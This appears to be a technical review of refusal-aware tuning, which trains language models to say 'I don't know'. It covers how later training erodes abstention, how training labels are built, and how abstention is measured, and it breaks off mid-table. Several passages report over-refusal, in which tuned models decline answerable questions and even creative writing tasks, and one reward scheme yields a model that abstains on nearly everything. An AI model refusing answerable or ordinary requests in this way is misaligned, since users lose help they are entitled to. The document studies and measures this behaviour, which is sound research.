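# Durability and Generalization of Abstention Learned Through Refusal-Aware Tuning

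## What refusal-aware tuning teaches and how training can change it

Refusal-aware tuning trains a language model to say "I don't know" when it has no correct answer to give. Developers ask the model a large set of questions and check its replies. In the training data, they keep the answers to the questions it got right and replace the rest with an expression of ignorance. Then they train the model on the result. Hanning Zhang and colleagues published R-Tuning, a version widely used for comparison, in 2024. The goal is abstention, which here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, never on safety grounds. Abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly is called over-refusal.

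Later training can undo abstention, even when the new material is unrelated to the question. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data end before that date. The model replied that it knew of no such announcement and asked for more context. After the researchers trained it on PISTOL, a set of synthetic facts unrelated to the question, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." Another copy, trained with a lighter method, named Ringo Starr. Llama3's original caution came from Meta's training, which may have included refusal-aware examples, so the case doesn't show how much of the lost abstention came from refusal-aware tuning.

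### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary is the line between the questions a given model can answer correctly from its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the questions it cannot. Researchers cannot read this boundary directly from the weights, so they estimate it by asking the same question several times. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) treats a fact as unknown if the model fails to produce it under normal conditions, though it acknowledges that the model may still hold the fact. The paper tested a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, by asking each question five times with different worked examples in the prompt. On HaluEval, a general question set, the model was wrong all five times on 48% of questions and right all five times on 12%. The other 40% fell in between, so the boundary is a band rather than a sharp line. Its position also depends partly on the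 grading method, since the always-wrong share rose to 67% when answers were scored by exact text match instead of by a second model.

Questions beyond the boundary come in two kinds. An unknown question has an answer, but this particular model lacks it. The Farrell question is an example for Llama3. Another example, from *What Models Know*, is "Where was the host of Pressure Pad born?", which Llama 3.2-3B wrongly answered with "Glasgow" after ordinary training. A different model might answer both correctly.

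An unanswerable question has no correct answer for any model to give. "Which country is Bergadena in?" has no answer because Bergadena doesn't exist. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) made up the name for *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by combining "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". "Why did Marie Curie decline her second Nobel Prize?" has no answer because she accepted the prize.

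Much of the apparent disagreement in the evidence comes from mixing these two kinds. A model can learn to abstain on unanswerable questions by detecting a strange name or an odd premise, without any information about gaps in its own knowledge. The Farrell question offers no such clue because it looks just like a question the model could answer. Even Shen and colleagues, whose example concerns a real event, took their main abstention scores from fictitious questions. Two studies of the same model may therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether abstention holds up, and both may be correct.

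Current leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures this with a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. In fall 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but guessed far more often. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 46, so it must have answered wrongly on about 22% of all questions, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. A low rate also needs careful interpretation, because a model can lower it by abstaining on questions it could have answered.

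### The kinds of training involved

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model questions with written answers and adjust its weights to make each word of those answers more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether the model had any basis for an answer. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer resources, leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. These small additions can still change behaviour a good deal, as they did in the copy of Llama3 that named Ringo Starr, which was trained with LoRA.

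Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A rule or a second model scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Whoever designs the scoring decides how abstention scores relative to a right or a wrong answer.

Researchers also use probes, which don't change the model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Kaplan and colleagues used one to test whether a model's activations indicated that a name referred to a city. A probe can also test whether activations still separate known from unknown questions in a model that has stopped abstaining.

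### Why unfamiliar facts teach guessing

Suppose the training data contain the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County". Before any fine-tuning, Google's PaLM 2-S tended to answer Louisiana, New Mexico or Texas. It had no association between Benedict and Hubbard County for training to strengthen. Training can more easily reduce the error on this example by making the model more likely to name a place confidently after any question that begins "Where is". The model may never learn the county, but the tendency to name a place carries over to other questions.

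The Benedict question comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to PaLM 2-S in ten different prompts, taking the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They labelled a question Unknown if none of these answers was right (36% of the set) and HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts (24%). The rest fell into two middle categories. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions and trained the model for up to 50 passes over the data.

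The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. At its best point, usually after five to ten passes, it had absorbed most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown ones made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. A simple linear formula fitted the results well (R² of 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is Unknown and learned)

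Learning an Unknown fact thus lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. The pattern also held, at less than half the strength, for seven types of relation absent from training. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after all 50 passes.

These runs measure lost accuracy, not lost abstention, because the model answered every question. In a final experiment, Gekhman and colleagues introduced abstention by relabelling the Unknown half of a training set "I don't know". The last two columns below come from multiplying their figures.

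| Label on Unknown examples | Training length | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | Early stop | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Real answer | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

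When training stopped early, relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and about seven right answers per hundred questions. It also prevented long training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a fine-tuned model falls back on when it does not know. Their hypothesis was that training on unfamiliar examples produces a "blind guess", the one distribution of responses that gives the lowest total error across all the unfamiliar examples without regard to the particular question:

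P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the training target for example i, and L is the training error. The model will produce names if the targets are invented-looking names, and will abstain if they are "I don't know".

They tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one run on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they compared a model trained with "I don't know" labels on the unfamiliar examples against one trained with the same number placed at random. Only the first abstained more as questions grew less familiar, which shows that the placement of the labels, not their number, ties abstention to knowledge.

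Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. This is because, when abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%.

Both studies used a single model. Kang and colleagues also drew all their test questions from the same source as the training questions, so their results provide little evidence about new subjects.

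Later work has confirmed the effect in more realistic data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, took crowd-written conversations, broke the answers into single claims, and checked which claims the base model Qwen3-4B could recall. They then trained three versions of the model, each on 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in those answers. When asked for 500 biographies, the version trained on all known claims refused 214 times, the version trained on half known claims refused 13 times, and the version trained on no known claims refused 4 times. Changing the ordinary answers was enough to cancel the effect of the refusal examples, and nearly all of the drop had already occurred when half the claims were known. The answers with no known claims also contained somewhat fewer claims, 12.6 on average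 against 16.5.

The explanation for the lost accuracy has changed more. Kaplan and colleagues repeated Gekhman's experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and again saw accuracy on previously known facts fall, by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. They then taught a model about invented places, some with name-like labels such as Bergadena and others with random codes. If the damage came from a learned habit of guessing, both kinds of label should have done equal harm. With a million new facts, the name-like labels lowered accuracy by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan there too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable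 even in unrelated contexts.

This does not overturn Kang's account, because Kaplan and colleagues did not test abstention. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Most likely, two things happen at once. Learning unfamiliar facts damages neighbouring knowledge, which shifts the boundary of what the model knows. Training on answers that have no basis in the model's knowledge also teaches it to answer regardless, which weakens its tendency to abstain beyond that boundary.

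### Three separate questions

Whether a model's abstention can be trusted after tuning comes down to three questions:

- Transfer: does the model abstain on unknown questions, and still answer known ones, in subject areas and question formats that were absent from its refusal-aware training?
- Persistence: after further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, does the model still abstain on the questions it still cannot answer?
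- Match with current knowledge: after training has changed what the model knows, does it answer what it has learned and abstain on what it has lost?

A model can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose a company tunes a model on trivia, and the model also abstains sensibly on medical questions, which shows good transfer. If the company then trains it on 5,000 customer records and it begins to invent details about customers who are not in the records, persistence has failed, much as it did for Llama3.

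Now suppose that the same training leaves every old abstention in place. The model still says "I don't know" to everything it could not answer before, including questions about the 5,000 customers whose records it has just learned. Its abstentions have all persisted, but they now match its knowledge poorly. The opposite mismatch can also occur. If learning the new records makes the model forget 15 in every 100 facts it used to know, as in Kaplan's experiment, it may go on answering questions about those facts as confidently as before, but wrongly. A test that reuses the old list of unknown questions would show no change.

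## Building the training data

How often a model abstains after refusal-aware tuning depends largely on how developers test it beforehand and what they write in the training data for the questions it fails.

### The R-Tuning procedure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, worked with three early open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the untuned model every question in the training set once.
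2. Compare each reply with the answer key. A short answer counts as right if the correct answer appears in its first few words. In multiple choice, the model's most probable option must match the key.
3. Put the questions it got right in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
4. Write the targets. Every question keeps its correct answer, followed by the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The target ends with "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set.
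5. Fine-tune the model on both sets together.

The last step uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives each token (word or piece of a word) of the target a high probability:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token and T is the number of tokens. Only the answer and the statement of certainty count towards the loss, so the model does not learn to reproduce the questions. After training, the model answers first and then completes the sentence "I am …". If it completes the sentence with "unsure", a developer can withhold the answer and treat the response as an abstention.

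An unsupervised variant sorts the questions without the answer key. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, with some randomness in the sampling (temperature 0.7), and measured how much they disagreed by their entropy:

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the ten samples that gave answer j. The entropy is 0 when all ten agree and about 2.3 when all ten differ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy received "I am unsure". The researchers compared the two versions by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The variant did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU.

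### A worked example

The first four questions below come from *R-Tuning*, but their counts are invented. The fifth question and its count come from Becker and colleagues, whose base model, Qwen3-4B, answered 27% all ten times, across five wordings of the question. The correct figure is about 85%.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Share right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Jakarta 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
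| Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? | Paris 8, Lyon 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | Physics 5, music 3, chemistry 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | New York 4, Chicago 3, Boston 2, Miami 1 | 0.1 | 1.28 |
| How much of the matter in the universe is dark matter? | 27% 10 | 0 | 0 |

The share of right answers estimates the model's capability on a question, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines as its expected accuracy over all the responses it might give. Developers pick a threshold to turn this share into a label, and published thresholds vary widely. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) required ten right answers out of ten. By that rule, the model knows only the Lion Air question and should abstain on the other four. A threshold of 0.5 adds Le Bas and DuBridge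 to the known set. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) used a threshold of 0.1, which also adds Willenborg, a question the model answered correctly once in ten tries. The original R-Tuning tested only one answer per question, which could put DuBridge in either set.

The entropy rule mislabels questions that the model consistently answers wrong. Ten identical wrong answers have the same entropy as ten identical right ones, so the question gets the label "I am sure". The rule also marks a fixed half of the questions as unsure, so a strong model receives as many "unsure" labels as a weak one.

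Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA with labels built at different thresholds to measure how the threshold affects behaviour. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer right answers and abstained correctly more often, and the sum of the two increased. Part of that increase may come from the scoring, because under the strictest threshold the model gets credit for abstaining on a question it answers correctly nine times in ten. The strict labels also led to heavy over-refusal. Under them, 45% of the test questions counted as known, but the tuned model answered only 29% of all questions correctly and abstained on another 19% that it knew.

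Developers can also avoid committing to one threshold. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on the labels from all ten thresholds and put a line before each question stating the confidence level that applied, so that an operator can choose how cautious the model is. *Alignment for Honesty* included the expected accuracy in the training targets. Compared with a hard cutoff at 0.1, a version with numerical confidence raised abstention on unknown questions from 48% to 61%, but over-refusal also rose from 10% to 12% and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

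### Replacing the answer or adding to it

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to each uncertain question with an expression of ignorance. They preferred to append "I am unsure" to the answer because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from, and because it teaches the model only to answer or abstain, not to answer with a degree of confidence. Replacement can also make a model abstain on most questions. After replacement training on MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only about 10% of test questions in the subjects it had trained on and 13% in other subjects.

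Unlike replacement, however, appending leaves the unfamiliar answers in the targets, which risks the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found after long training.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared the two formats on Llama 3.2-3B, using a special "I don't know" token as the marker. Its HaluEval figures imply that when the marker was appended, the model gave unmarked answers that were right for 26% of questions and wrong for 31%. When the marker replaced the whole answer, the figures imply that the model was right on 21%, wrong on about 16%, and abstained on the rest. The paper favors appending, but a developer for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good should prefer replacement.

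The position of an added marker also matters. The model marked 27% of its right answers when the marker came before the answer, and 11% when it came at the end. A model that has already written its answer has more information for judging whether the answer is sound.

### A fixed phrase or a contextual reply

Cheng and colleagues used the same sentence for every abstention, beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Fixed wording makes abstentions easy to count because a program can search for it. But one of their models sometimes reworded the sentence when asked about invented entities, so the researchers had to search for a shorter part of it.

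The replacement version of R-Tuning used 16 abstention phrases, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know". Several of these describe a question that nobody can answer. As a result, the tuned model replied that it is impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he died in Paris. The model was right to abstain but gave a false reason. Varied phrases therefore need to be grouped by reason, with one group for questions whose answer the model does not know and another for questions that nobody can answer.

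In a contextual reply, the model can say which part of a question it cannot answer and still help with the rest. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, suggests that more varied expressions and subjects may help abstention generalize. The survey proposes this for future work, so it is not yet evidence against the fixed phrase.

### How many abstention examples

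The share of abstention examples strongly affects the tuned model's behavior. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) held the training set at 20,000 questions and varied how many were paired with abstentions instead of answers. As the share of abstentions rose, the tuned model gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. No mixture eliminated both over-refusal and wrong answers.

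Even a small share of refusals in the training data can affect how often a model abstains. Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 conversations, 302 of which (9%) ended in a refusal for lack of knowledge. The model then declined to write 252 of 500 requested biographies. When they kept only 100 of the refusals (3% of the data) and left the other conversations unchanged, it declined 66 of the 500.

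The right share of refusal examples in the training data depends on the model and the questions. Basing the share on the model's test results ties it to what the model knows, but a difficult question set then produces a cautious model.

### One subject area or several

Zhang and colleagues trained on single datasets and on a mixture of five. They argue that abstention is a general skill that training on several datasets strengthens, and they report gains on a dataset outside the mixture. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average precision across six test sets was 69.1, against 68.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture, but it was about 16 points higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and about 10 points lower on MMLU.

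The mixture also combined different kinds of failure. HotpotQA questions came with documents that contained the answer, so a wrong reply showed poor reading more than missing knowledge. A developer who mixes datasets should check that "uncertain" means the same thing in each. Wen and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a general skill.

### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

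The best argument for LoRA comes from a 2024 study by Brahman and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues summarize. Full fine-tuning made models refuse too much and forget general abilities, and LoRA eased both problems. This fits with how LoRA limits the amount training can change a model. The study covered many kinds of noncompliance, including refusing harmful requests, so it applies only partly to abstaining when a model lacks knowledge. LoRA also doesn't protect learned abstention during later training, as the Llama3 copy that named Ringo Starr showed.

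### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

R-Tuning treats a question the model almost always gets right the same as one it got right by luck. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method of *What Models Know*, replaces this split with a score. This knowledge score, KS, is the share of right answers in the paper's five-prompt test, as judged by a second model, Gemma-3 12B. Each training example then gets a weight:

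w = (5 × KS + 1) / 6

A fully known example has weight 1, and one the model never answered correctly has weight 1/6. Training multiplies each example's loss by its weight, so unfamiliar answers affect the model less. Only examples with a score of zero get the "I don't know" marker after the answer.

Exact text matching would again have produced more zeros. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it scored 40% of questions zero, compared with 14% for the judge model. In a check of 500 HaluEval replies, the judge's labels matched a human annotator's 93% of the time, compared with 63% for exact matching. Many of the labels from exact matching would have trained the model to treat correct answers as uncertain because their wording differed from the reference answer.

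Knowledge-weighted tuning sharply reduced over-refusal. On HaluEval, it put the marker on 11% of the model's right answers, compared with 50% for R-Tuning. Over half of this improvement came from the stricter test for the marker, since a version with equal weights marked 22%. Standard accuracy, which also counts marked answers, was 0.1 to 1.9 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on the three test sets.

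However, the model also left many more wrong answers unmarked. This table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows unmarked answers as a share of all questions.

| Test set | R-Tuning: right | R-Tuning: wrong | Knowledge-weighted: right | Knowledge-weighted: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 15% | 7% | 26% | 31% |
| MedQA (medical) | 5% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| SciQ (science) | 36% | 9% | 60% | 29% |

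On SciQ, the method added slightly more right answers than wrong ones, but on the other two datasets it added at least two wrong answers for every right one. R-Tuning's excessive caution might still be safer for a medical assistant.

### Dropping the ambiguous questions

An and colleagues start from the same problem and solve it by leaving questions out. Their method, GeoDe, uses a probe to find questions for which the label is doubtful, such as those the model got right by a lucky guess. It works as follows:

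1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and record which ones it gets right.
2. For each question, take the activations in the model's last layer at the final token of the question. These numbers form a vector x.
3. Train a linear probe to predict from x whether the model's answer was right. The probe learns a weight vector w and a constant b, which define a flat boundary between the two groups.
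4. For each of the remaining 77,000 or so questions, compute the signed distance from that boundary, d = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖.
5. Keep the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary on either side. Those with positive d keep the correct answer, and those with negative d get "I don't know".

A second version uses the activations from after the model has written its answer. In both versions the probe assigns the labels for fine-tuning, so nobody has to check the model's answers to the 77,000 questions.

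The probe did little better than chance on the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, which supports calling them ambiguous. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared training sets by a reliability score that combines correct answering with correct abstention. Training on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary scored 77.6, compared with 74.6 for the middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. R-Tuning scored 75.0. Keeping too few questions also lowered the score, to 68.1 with only the farthest 6%.

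A much simpler filter draws ten answers per question and keeps only the questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. It scored 76.2, 1.4 points below the first version of GeoDe and 0.6 above the second. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping doubtful questions, whatever the method, and the probe's main advantage is that it needs no repeated sampling.

GeoDe made the model answer fewer questions correctly when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer. The untuned model answered 71% of these questions correctly and 29% wrongly. R-Tuning lowered these figures to 61% and 12%, and the first version of GeoDe lowered them to 52% and 9%. An and colleagues tested only short answers, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. GeoDe also leaves examples from the ambiguous band out of the training data, so the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalizes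 from the clear cases.

### Editing answers claim by claim

A long answer can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, labels each claim separately. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, breaks every training answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

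The rewritten dark matter answer still explains that dark matter is a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field, but it omits the 85% figure. When a user asked which song some lyrics came from, the base model named the wrong song in all ten attempts, so a refusal replaced the whole answer.

The procedure kept 79% of the claims that needed knowledge in the 3,467 usable conversations and cost $44 in model fees. It raised the share of correct claims in the model's biographies to 56%, from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers. But the number of correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, largely because the model refused so many of the requests. On questions about invented concepts, the model declined 66% of the unanswerable ones, up from 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were to answerable questions. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts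 in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were creative writing tasks that required no particular knowledge.

### What the labels fix in place

Every method above bases its labels on tests of one checkpoint, a saved version of a model. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat abstained more often on questions it could answer when it was trained with labels made for other models. It abstained despite knowing the answer on 19% of test questions with its own labels, 28% with labels made for Mistral-7B, and 36% with labels made for Baichuan2-7B. The other models' label sets also contained more abstentions, which explains part of the rise. A later version of the same model is a closer match than a different model, but its knowledge will also have changed. A model's knowledge can change even during refusal-aware tuning, a problem that the later method CRaFT tries to correct.

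The labels also depend on how the test questions are worded. Becker and colleagues' pipeline removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, although nine of the base model's ten answers gave the right year. The questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one. The pipeline kept a nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, because its questions mentioned Kraków.

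Finally, the labels cover only the subjects in the question set. Under Cheng's ten-out-of-ten rule, 45% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat, but only 25% of those in Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. A model tuned on TriviaQA learns how often to abstain on questions that are much easier for it than real searches.

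## Measuring abstention before and after a change

A model that says "I don't know" to everything scores perfectly on a set of unanswerable questions, and training can produce such a model. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) rewarded a model for matching its stated confidence to the agreement among its sampled answers, but not for answering correctly. The model learned to abstain on almost every question, so its abstention score was high and its answering score was close to zero.

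A useful test therefore includes questions the model should answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports how often the model abstains on unanswerable questions and how often it responds "I don't know" to answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) calls the second rate the false refusal rate. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a simple summary score. A model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable and 20% of answerable questions scores 70 points, while one that always abstains, or abstains at random, scores about 0.

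Other studies measure recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that are on such questions. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) focused on recall in *AbstentionBench* because the 20 models they tested generally had high precision. Focusing on recall is risky after training that encourages abstention, because such training can raise recall while lowering precision, as Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite method did.

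The difference between the two rates is also flawed, because it penalizes a model for abstaining on answerable questions it doesn't know the answer to. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the answerable questions and abstains perfectly will abstain on the other 40%, so it scores only 60 points. Guessing on those questions would raise its score.

### Four outcomes

For questions that have an answer, a fair test separates four outcomes:

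- Correct answer.
- Wrong answer.
- Justified abstention: the model abstains and would have answered wrongly.
- Over-refusal: the model abstains and would have answered correctly.

To tell a justified abstention from an over-refusal, the tester has to find out what answer the model would have given, usually by asking again and requiring one.

Suppose a company asks a model 1,000 factual questions and requires an answer to each. The model gets 600 right and 400 wrong. After refusal-aware tuning, it answers 700 of the same questions and abstains on 300. These invented counts show what happened to each group:

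| | Right after | Wrong after | Abstains after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 525 | 15 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 110 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 575 | 125 | 300 | 1,000 |

If tuning has not changed what the model knows about the 300 questions, 240 of the abstentions are justified and 60 are over-refusals.

Whether this change looks like an improvement depends on which single score is used. Accuracy over all questions fell from 60% to 57.5%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 12.5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that overall accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer, while the share of wrong answers treats it as a right one. Accuracy minus the share of wrong answers scores an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Accuracy on the answered questions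 alone ignores abstentions, so it doesn't show how many questions the model declined.

### Coverage, risk and matched coverage

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, coverage fell from 100% to 70%, and risk fell from 40% to 17.9% (125 of 700 answers).

Measuring abstention requires both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model has lower risk, but the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed.

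With selective answering, the tester can match coverage by ranking the original model's 1,000 answers by a confidence score and keeping the top 700, then compare their risk with the tuned model's 17.9%. If both versions already abstain by themselves, the tester can withhold the least confident answers from the version that abstains less until the coverages match. The comparison has to use the lower coverage because the other version gave no answers to the questions it abstained on.

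Two other measures do not require choosing a coverage level. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. AUROC does not measure how many answers are right, whereas AURC also improves when the model gets more answers right. R-Tuning's average-precision scores also depend on both accuracy and the ordering of answers.

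### Splitting risk into answering and abstaining

At fixed coverage, risk can fall because the model answers more questions correctly or because it chooses better which ones to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two effects. It starts from a count of wrong answers:

wrong after = wrong before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

"Corrected" counts questions that went from wrong to right, and "broken" counts those that went from right to wrong. "Wrong answers withheld" counts questions the model got wrong before and now declines. In the example, this gives 400 − (50 − 15) − 240 = 125.

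With N questions and coverage c, the model answers cN of them. Dividing each term by cN turns the count into risk:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

The terms are:

- r₀ is the risk before the change, when the model answered everything. Dividing by c expresses the original errors as a share of the smaller number of questions now answered.
- G_ans, the answering gain, is (corrected − broken)/cN.
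- G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the model originally got wrong.
- (1 − c)/c is the number of abstentions per answered question, which converts G_dis to the same scale as the other terms.

For the 1,000 questions, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.7, G_ans is 35/700 = 0.05 and G_dis is 240/300 = 0.8:

r(0.7) = 0.571 − 0.050 − 0.429 × 0.8 = 0.179

The last term, 34.3 points, overstates the benefit of good abstention. A model that abstained at random would have a G_dis of 0.4, because 40% of its original answers were wrong, and its risk would stay at 40%. Measured from that baseline, risk fell by 22.1 points. Better abstention accounts for 0.429 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 17.1 points, and better answering for 5. The tuning also broke 15 answers, which can't be seen from the net figure of 35, so the full table should appear beside the formula.

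The formula assumes that the original model answered every question. If the model abstained on some, the tester needs forced answers to those questions before applying the formula.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the formula to compare selective answering with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that scores right answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. Both started from the same model and had the same coverage. These are averages over three models and three question sets:

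| Method | G_ans | G_dis |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Selective answering by token probability | 0% | 59.5% |
| Selective answering by the model's own true-or-false check | 0% | 74.8% |
| Selective answering by semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |

Semantic entropy is similar to the entropy score in R-Tuning's unsupervised variant, but it groups the ten sampled answers by meaning. Using it to select which answers to withhold worked as well as TruthRL's selection. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, so the researchers trained answering and selection separately.

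One of the nine cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, closely resembles the worked example. The model's figures imply that it originally got about 40% wrong, and the comparison used 73% coverage. TruthRL reached a risk of 16.2%, against 22.1% for selective answering by semantic entropy, but their G_dis values differed by less than a point, so a fall in risk after retraining is not enough to show that abstention has improved. Token probability had a G_dis of only 44%, barely better than withholding answers at random.

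### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed the Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* to measure how closely a model's abstentions match the questions it can't answer correctly, regardless of how often it abstains. The index estimates the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model abstains and the probability that it would answer wrongly. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two probabilities are uncorrelated.

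The test has two passes:

1. Ask every question with a prompt that lets the model reply "UNANSWERED".
2. Ask the questions it declined again, with a prompt that requires an answer.

The results fill a two-by-two table of abstained or answered against right or wrong. A single reply does not reveal either probability, so the method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to abstain and one for difficulty. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model abstains when the abstention score passes a threshold, and errs when the difficulty score passes another. The observed abstention and error rates set the thresholds. The method then finds the ρ that makes the table most likely and converts it to a rank correlation:

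Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

If the tuned model in the example still got 240 of its 300 declined questions wrong when forced to answer, its index would be about 0.8.

The index should stay stable when a prompt encourages more caution, because such a prompt moves the abstention threshold for every question without changing the questions' order. Pan and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four prompts encouraging different amounts of caution. Across five models, the index varied by an average of 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the abstention rate and 19% for accuracy on answered questions. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, at 23%. This stability across prompts is the best evidence for the method's assumption, because the formula can fit almost any single two-by-two table exactly.

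The researchers tested 16 model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier. Eight of them show the range:

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Abstained | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
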